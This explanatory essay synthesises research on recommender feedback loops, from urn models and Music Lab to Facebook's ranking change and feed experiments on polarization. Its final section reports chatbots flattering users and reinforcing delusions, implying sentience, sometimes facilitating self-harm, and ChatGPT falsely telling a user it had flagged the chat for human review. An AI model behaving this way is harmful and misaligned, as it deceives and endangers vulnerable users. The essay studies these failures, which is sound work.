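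The first two visitors both click on A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and both click on B with the same probability. Each of the two mixed orders has probability 1/6, so A is equally likely to gain zero, one or two clicks. For any number of visitors *n*, every possible number of clicks for A is equally likely. A particular sequence with *k* clicks for A has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever its order, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*. As *n* grows, A's final share of clicks therefore becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a share of 3 per cent is as likely as one of 50 per cent.

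One of the two videos ends up with more than 90 per cent of the clicks in a fifth of all runs, and with more than three quarters in half of them. The early visitors largely decide which video wins, because the first click moves A's share from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth moves it by less than a thousandth. The video that gets the first click finishes ahead three times out of four. An engineer who knew the rule exactly and had tested both videos thoroughly still could not predict which would win, though the data would show a clear favourite afterwards.

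This depends on the videos being exactly equal and on exposure exactly following past clicks. If people who saw B were 5 per cent less likely to click than people who saw A, A would win in the long run, but B's clicks as a fraction of A's would halve only with roughly every millionfold increase in clicks. If the recommender chose at random a tenth of the time, the shares of two equal videos would eventually even out, but the imbalance would halve only with every thousandfold increase in clicks, and few videos last that long.

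An experiment with real listeners found much the same mixture of merit and luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They split the others at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

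They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is about the simplest recommender possible. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still affected success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

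Salganik and colleagues attributed the difference between the versions to stronger social influence. Position may also have contributed, since people often try what is at the top of a list even if they don't care what others think. The distinction hardly matters for a recommender, because past downloads lead to new ones either way. The visitors could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs, so the researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets. They concluded that experts who fail to pick hits may still be competent, because part of the outcome is not yet determined when they make their forecasts.

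### From degenerate loops to simulated shoppers

The urn and Music Lab concern the fate of songs and videos. Other researchers have studied how the loop changes a person's interests. In an influential early paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, represent a user's interest in an item as a number that changes with each exposure. They call the loop *degenerate* if that number eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began, towards obsession or aversion.

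A user's interest in an item can drift to an extreme under weak conditions. Suppose each exposure has at least some chance of raising interest when it is above a certain level, and at least some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. If the system keeps showing the item forever, interest will eventually pass any limit, upward or downward. If the average change in each direction also stays above some minimum size, and no single change exceeds a fixed size, interest never comes back.

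A recommender can change only how fast a user's interests become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who receives five items at a time and whose interest in each rises slightly with a click and falls slightly without one. Interests became extreme fastest when the system accurately identified the items that would hook the user most quickly and always showed those. They moved more slowly under two standard algorithms that explore some of the time, and slowest when the system chose items at random. Greater accuracy, which engineers usually want, therefore sped up the change. Exploration slowed it, but could also help a system discover the most habit-forming items. The one reliable remedy was a supply of new items that grew fast enough for the system to limit how often it showed any one of them.

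These results follow from the simulation's assumptions more than from evidence about people. Every click raises interest by the same amount, no matter how many came before, and nobody gets bored or takes a break. Jiang and colleagues chose rules they had already proved to be degenerate, so the simulation could compare how fast interests degenerate but couldn't show that real interests behave this way. The field evidence they reviewed was divided.

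Bhagat and colleagues reached a similar theoretical conclusion by assuming that users' tastes drift slightly towards what they are shown. They also ran a live test on a large video platform, where they lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who regularly saw a lot of them. Engagement among these people rose by 2 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that the feed was simply giving them what they wanted, and it fits a feedback loop that had led the feed to show them too many of these videos. But the test didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted, so the ranking could have been wrong about these users from the beginning.

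More recent simulations start from records of real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the loop makes each shopper's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Four months later, the team largely withdrew the claim about individual diversity in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They used the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two further years of choices, with eight different recommenders retrained every month. Simulated users picked from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the *adoption rate*, of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Otherwise they chose from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and random unfamiliar ones.

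They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes all their items equally often and rises towards 1 as a few items dominate. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, and someone who buys one nine times and the other once scores 0.4.

When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group month by month, the coefficient rose steadily at every adoption rate, meaning that every group's habits narrowed. At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally had lower coefficients, which made recommendations seem to broaden their habits. This effect was strong on Last.fm and slight on Amazon. But the adoption rate mainly affected the coefficient's starting level and hardly affected how it changed over time. For example, if light adopters go from 0.3 to 0.5 and heavy adopters from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented figures), a comparison at the end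 shows only that heavy adopters are more diverse, although both groups have narrowed by the same amount.

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, diversity fell even when the adoption rate was zero and nobody followed recommendations. This casts doubt on their view that the feedback loop caused the narrowing, at least if the loop is supposed to run through the recommender. The simulated users' own choices are a more likely cause, because they draw 40 per cent of their independent options from their past favourites and another 40 per cent from whatever is popular. The measure may add to the effect, because it covers a person's whole history, and repeat purchases accumulate as that history grows. A lower coefficient doesn't always mean that users explored more. With one recommender on Last.fm, it reflected a more even spread of listening among artists the user already played.

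The findings on total demand are firmer, since here the adoption rate had an effect. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases together rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and the similarity between customers more than doubled. Another method, ItemKNN, directed more demand to less popular products, and on Last.fm the changes were small throughout. In both datasets concentration rose more and more slowly, as if approaching a ceiling, unlike the endless growth in the model of Jiang and colleagues. How much a loop concentrates demand therefore seems to depend on the market and on the algorithm, which an engineer can change.

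### The sleep-reminder experiment

Simulated users behave as their designers programmed them to. The best evidence of what a feedback loop does with real users comes from a bedtime-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues describe, on a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it gave these videos a small ranking bonus between one and five in the morning for a randomly chosen 10 per cent of its users. The bonus ended for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so the campaign boosted at most one video per user, on an app that serves each person about 400 a day.

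Luo and colleagues sampled 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half of them from the group with the bonus. Contrary to the campaign's stated aim, the bonus group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between one and five in the morning during the campaign week than the control group did. Their total use was 2.18 per cent higher.

Both figures are *intention-to-treat* estimates, which compare everyone the platform assigned to the bonus with everyone it did not, whether or not they received a reminder. Only 18.5 per cent of the treated group received one, as did 2.3 per cent of the control group, because the videos could also appear without the bonus. To estimate the effect on people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues essentially divided the average effect by the difference between those shares. For these people, late-night use rose by 93 per cent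 and total use by 13.5 per cent. This estimate assumes that the bonus affected people only by putting a reminder in their feed. The figures can't be converted into minutes because the published data are in standardised units.

The effects shrank after the campaign but did not vanish. In a separate week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8 per cent higher during the campaign, 6.9 per cent higher a week later and still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after it. Total use stayed up by a little under 1 per cent for six weeks, though in some of those weeks the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. After that, it was indistinguishable from chance.

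Two checks suggest that the increase was real. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign, and so could not have received the bonus, used it equally in both groups. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, didn't change either. But among people who had not used the app at night in the week before, the treated group spent about 2 per cent less time on it at night than the control group, as the campaign intended, although this could well be chance.

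Luo and colleagues think the reminder to sleep kept people awake because the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. The bonus put one in front of them, they watched it, and the algorithm learned from their reaction and served them a feed they liked better. The campaign thus gave the recommender data that its own earlier choices had kept it from collecting.

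The researchers could not look inside the algorithm, so they used the feeds to infer what it had learned. The ranking bonus ended with the campaign week, but the treated group's recommendations stayed different for the next eight weeks. Compared with the control group, games had a 3.9 per cent larger share of the feed and anime a 2.5 per cent larger share, while the share for books was 2.4 per cent smaller and for cars 1.8 per cent smaller. Across 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most.

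Luo and colleagues also separated what the system recommended from the share of recommendations that people watched. That share rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the share should have risen mainly in categories close to celebrity videos.

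The case for learning is plausible but indirect, and some of it is weak. Luo and colleagues predicted the largest effects for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The share of celebrity videos also grew by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than that of games. If the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, one would expect that category to gain more.

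A change in people's habits could explain much of this. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so even without an algorithm's help. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, so more viewing at three in the morning could by itself produce a feed with more games and fewer books. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would lead people to repeat what they watched before instead of shifting the mix of categories, but this doesn't rule out a habit of watching at a different hour. They also concede that the reminders might have made people fonder of the app in general, though the lack of any effect on live broadcasts counts against this. The two groups may also have affected each other because they share a model, which would probably make the estimates too low.

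The platform could tell the explanations apart with one more experiment, showing the short reminder video to two random groups and keeping one group's reactions out of the training data. If late-night use then stayed high only in the group whose reactions the algorithm had learned from, the algorithm would be the cause. If it stayed high in both groups, the video alone would have changed people's habits.

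## How ranking changes what people publish and read

The bedtime reminders changed which videos an app showed, but not which videos people made. Over months or years, a ranking rule can change what people make too. Newspapers, political parties and cookery channels watch which of their posts reach an audience, then make more like them. Ordinary users do much the same. Lerman notes that people adapt how they express themselves towards what gets a strong response. The recommender then chooses from different posts and retrains on people's reactions to them. This second feedback loop is slower than the first because it depends on what people decide to write, film and pay for.

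Some invented figures show how a designer can miss the effect of ranking on what people publish. Suppose a tenth of all new posts are angry, and the feed shows posts in proportion to the supply. A new rule makes each angry post twice as likely to appear, so angry posts now fill 18 per cent of the feed (0.2 ÷ 1.1). Engineers will get that figure whether they replay last month's posts or run an A/B test. Then producers notice what spreads, and angry posts grow to 30 per cent of the supply and 46 per cent of the feed. If the company then retests by giving some users the old rule, those users will see 30 per cent, and the new rule will appear to add 16 percentage points. It has actually added 36, because without it the supply would have stayed at 10 per cent.

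*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why A/B tests are bad at measuring how ranking changes what people publish: a company can't easily assign producers to separate groups, and producers take time to adapt. A third reason is that the tests are typically small. If one user in a hundred gets the new rule, a publisher whose angry posts reach twice as many of those users will gain only 1 per cent in total audience, which it is unlikely to notice.

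As a partial substitute, Hron and colleagues propose calculating what a rule rewards before release. They represent each user's tastes as a list of numbers *c* and each producer's item as a list *s*, as many recommenders do. The better the two match, the higher the score *c*·*s*. The chance that a user sees producer *i*'s item is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*c*·*s*ᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*c*·*s*ⱼ/τ),

where τ sets how much the system explores. If two items score 2 and 1, the better one appears 73 per cent of the time when τ = 1, but only 52 per cent when τ = 10. Each producer chooses *s* to be seen as often as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, no producer can gain by changing course alone, so the items in it are what the rule in effect rewards.

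The model predicts that producers will make things with broad appeal when the recommender explores more, and specialise when it explores less. When exposure is spread widely, a producer benefits from scoring moderately well with everybody. When only the top item is shown, a producer who comes second with everybody reaches nobody, and does better by coming first with a few people. Exploration can therefore slow the narrowing of one person's feed but might also make producers more alike. Hron and colleagues assume that producers know everything relevant and fully control how the recommender represents their work, and they consider full control the least realistic of their assumptions.

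Creators can also raise engagement without improving their work, for instance with a misleading headline. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who divide their effort between quality and such tricks. If the set of items is fixed, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement possible. Once creators respond to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. A company that cares only about engagement could therefore choose the wrong rule, and its tests on existing posts would support that choice because they leave out how creators respond.

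### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would try to get people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being. He presented the change as a sacrifice, writing that he expected time on Facebook "and some measures of engagement" to go down. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, gives the fullest account of what followed. The documents show that the company also had a second motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

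Facebook measured "meaningful" interaction in points. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points did not distinguish a friendly conversation from a quarrel. Before multipliers, an argument in which forty people each left one significant comment earned as many points as 1,200 likes.

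That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If only half of those comments counted as significant, they carried as much weight in the ranking as 240,000 likes. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

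Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar things. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even shifted their policies towards what did well on Facebook.

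All of these witnesses had an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that has become more hostile may want to blame an algorithm. But the parties were also admitting to something unflattering, and they said directly that they saw what spread and made more of it. Their accounts are good evidence that some producers adapted, but only weak evidence of how much published content changed overall. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15 months it covers followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could explain the rise on their own. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers an outside study of American party pages that found a shift in late 2018. The researchers said they could not establish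 the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Inside Facebook, the change looked like a success by several measures. Time on the platform fell, as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse, and the company's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshared posts. Internal memos said misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

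The data scientists focused on one component, "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, removing that component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to all content if it would substantially reduce engagement, according to an internal memo from April 2020. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

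A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That is true, but it doesn't address whether parties changed their posts in 2018. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. If so, Facebook did not anticipate the producers' response at first, but the response was no longer unanticipated by April 2019, when the researchers wrote their report.

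### Experiments on people's feeds

Researchers can't rerun 2018 under the old ranking rule, so they have altered or compared individual users' feeds, mostly in the United States, to find out whether ranking affects political attitudes. They focus mostly on *affective polarization*, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

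In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which the user then rated in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets alone. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the 0.47 difference would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68 per cent of the chronological ones. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about it (0.17).

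Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than the chronological ones, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell largely because the reordered feed had fewer tweets from the other party and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other party stayed about the same.

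The audit recorded reactions to single tweets, and such reactions may fade within minutes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, looked for a change in attitude after a week. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the following week, one group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23 per cent more than its own control group.

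The group that saw fewer became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and the group that saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in polarization. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that come within 0.2 degrees of zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the groups shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not the day after the experiment. The volunteers used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5 per cent political content, so the result may not hold for people who see little politics.

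Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the views of those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

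The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts afterwards, against 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and may differ from other users in ways that no survey recorded. Many had probably used the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment doesn't quite measure the effect of a first exposure.

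Larger experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 election found no measurable effect on attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with the company to reduce posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. Among 23,377 users, such posts made up 54 per cent of the control group's feed and 36 per cent of the treated group's. None of the eight attitudes studied changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their attitudes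 did not change significantly. Another experiment in the collaboration cut reshared posts, which Facebook employees had most suspected of causing harm in internal memos. It also found no change in attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

The longest of the experiments found a small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives promoted material such as constructive comments, reliable news or posts likely to interest both parties. On average, they reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about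 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change.

### How all of these results can be true

The experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues removed posts according to who shared them, and only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw was political. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts from feeds that were about a third political. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues that this difference helps to reconcile the findings, since hostility seems to matter more than ideological slant. The findings are also closer in size than the headlines suggest. The effect Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter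 of the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out. That can't be the whole explanation, because Nyhan and colleagues estimated that they could detect effects on affective polarization as small as about 0.02 in their sample.

Three months of a different feed may also be too short to change someone who has already chosen friends, pages and opinions over ten years on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture such cumulative effects, although they found no sign that the result depended on how long people had been members.

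More important for the slower loop, each experiment changed only a few people's feeds. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so the participants in the like-minded experiment were about one in 10,000, too few for any party to rewrite its posts for them. The experiments therefore held the supply of posts nearly constant, but the complaints from Poland and Spain were about that supply. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own audit. If users had already learnt to post what the algorithm rewarded, the chronological tweets were angrier than they would otherwise have been, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

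Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to work better if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would respond. This is plausible but untested, and creators might instead learn to write posts that a classifier wrongly labels as constructive. The lack of an effect on attitudes doesn't rule out an effect on what people publish, but it isn't evidence for one either. A platform could test for such an effect by changing its ranking in one country and comparing what political parties publish there with what parties publish in a similar country that keeps the old ranking.

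A change in what people publish could also matter even if no reader's opinions change. If parties attack each other more because attacks spread, public debate has become worse.

### The dispute over filter bubbles

The evidence is weaker than many popular accounts suggest for two well-known claims about ranking: that algorithms enclose people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable material, and that they lead people down "rabbit holes" to extremism. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, found that almost every study defines the terms differently. A filter bubble can mean a unique universe of information for each person, a group that prefers its own company, or a fall in the variety of someone's recommendations over time. Finding one of these is little evidence of the others.

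They propose testing separately whether engagement changes what people see, whether what people see changes what they think, and whether what they think changes what they engage with. Each link has some support, but the effects tend to be small or to depend on circumstances, and no study they knew of had measured all three on a real recommender. The first link often looks strongest in tests with automated accounts. But a program that watches every extreme video it finds is a poor model of a person, and such tests can greatly overstate how much extreme material a recommender offers. Milli and colleagues point out that people on YouTube often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they were looking for those channels.

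Facebook's own data also count against the strong version of the claim. In 2020, the median American user got 50 per cent of their feed from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Only 20.6 per cent of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, though Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a large group, at almost 48 million people.

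The critics are right that most people are not sealed off from opposing views, and that people's own choices account for much of what they see. But their objection doesn't apply to how producers change what they publish in response to ranking, because a political party can start publishing attacks that both its supporters and its opponents read.

### A simulated platform with AI users

Since outsiders can't change the feed for everyone on a real platform, some researchers build artificial platforms. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users, each a language model playing a character based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about the news, reposted, and followed each other. Each timeline held five posts from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from accounts they didn't follow.

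Three familiar problems emerged. About 92 per cent of follows stayed within a party. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. More partisan users also tended to have slightly more followers. That correlation averaged 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was practically zero. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies from the research literature, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to adopt.

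| Remedy | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly; no effect on partisanship |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Slightly more follows across parties and less advantage for partisan users, but attention slightly more concentrated |
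| Hide repost and follower counts | More following and reposting; otherwise little effect |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms, because reposts spread emotional material and build networks of followers. Their basic version doesn't quite support this, because it fills half of each timeline with strangers' most reposted posts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is the better test. Partisan sorting persisted there, as they argue, but the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so the ranking had evidently caused much of the inequality.

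Researchers can use a simulation like this to show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern, and to change everyone's feed at once, which was not possible in the field experiments. They can also use it to choose what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses AI users to compare candidate remedies before expensive human trials.

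The simulation can't show how strongly real people would respond. Language models have biases, and may play a loyal Republican or Democrat more consistently than most voters do. The basic results held up with two other models, but models trained on similar text could share the same flaw. Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper limits on what the remedies could achieve, but that holds only if real users would react no more strongly than the simulated ones. The simulation also leaves out the slower loop, since nobody in it gains money or votes by reaching more people.

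*CHASE* (2026) simulates producers who adapt. The simulated producers repeatedly revise documents so that a language model will rank them higher, as website owners might do to appear in AI search results. The ranking model never changes. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranking rewarded became a poorer guide to independently judged quality, and control runs showed that rewriting alone did not explain this. The pattern varied a good deal between subjects, and 20 rounds are weak evidence about the long run. Still, a test on only the original documents would have overestimated how well the ranker judged quality after producers adapted.

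## How chatbots and their users influence each other

Chatbots and their users change each other's behaviour through three feedback loops that run at different speeds. Within a conversation, the chatbot adopts and reinforces the user's framing of a subject, and the user builds on the answer. Across conversations, the product stores notes about the user, and the user gets into the habit of returning. Across versions of the model, the company turns people's ratings into a reward signal, so the answers users liked affect how the chatbot writes months later.

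Each loop can increase *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan, or tell someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

### Within a conversation

A chatbot's parameters don't change during a conversation, but its input does, because the software normally feeds the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers, back into the model before every reply. Suppose a user writes that a pattern in some numbers seems important, and the chatbot answers that it might be a real discovery. To the user, that answer looks like a second opinion. On the next turn, it is also part of the text the model continues, and more enthusiasm is a more likely continuation than sudden doubt.

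*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses a record of more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks, with his permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. When Brooks realised these claims were false and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the record, so software can detect at least some conversations like this.

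In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chatbot logs of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. They found participants through journalists, a call for volunteers and a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and left out logs without signs of delusion. They defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model to look for them in every message. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

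More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80 per cent, according to the paper's introduction). In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2 per cent it implied that it was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56 per cent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10 per cent. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may write more.

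These logs can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers chose people who had been through one. They also include no ordinary users for comparison. One of the most common behaviours that Moore and colleagues counted as sycophantic was summarising what the user had just written, which chatbots may do just as often in harmless conversations. The logs also can't establish whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Some of the 19 people might have become delusional without it, just as others have had delusions involving radio and television.

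In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to establishing causation by modelling the order of events in nearly the same logs. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades with every turn. They estimated the influence's initial strength and rate of fading for each of four paths. The last column of the table converts their average accumulated influence into a multiple of the odds.

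| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The user's messages influence the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's own earlier messages keep affecting its later ones. If every chatbot message endorsed the delusion, their combined influence on the next would grow to about four times that of a single message, compared with only 1.3 times for the user's messages. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion therefore tends to keep doing so, and a test should check both whether it gives a bad answer and whether it can recover from one.

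The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that each influences the other, but it doesn't prove it, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could make a user more delusional and change both sides' messages. The labelling may also exaggerate the links between neighbouring messages, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. An experiment could settle the question only by risking delusions in its participants.

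Newer models behave better in the same situations, though how much better depends on the company. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had current models write the next reply at each point. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 16 per cent of replies, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again. The original chatbots had done so in 86 per cent, but the researchers had picked stretches where they behaved badly, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is closer to 34 percentage points than to 70. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still showed delusional behaviour in 70 per cent of replies.

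Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41 per cent of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30 per cent. The test doesn't reproduce the feedback loop, because the users' messages were already fixed. A real user who got a more sceptical reply might have calmed down, or argued until the chatbot gave in.

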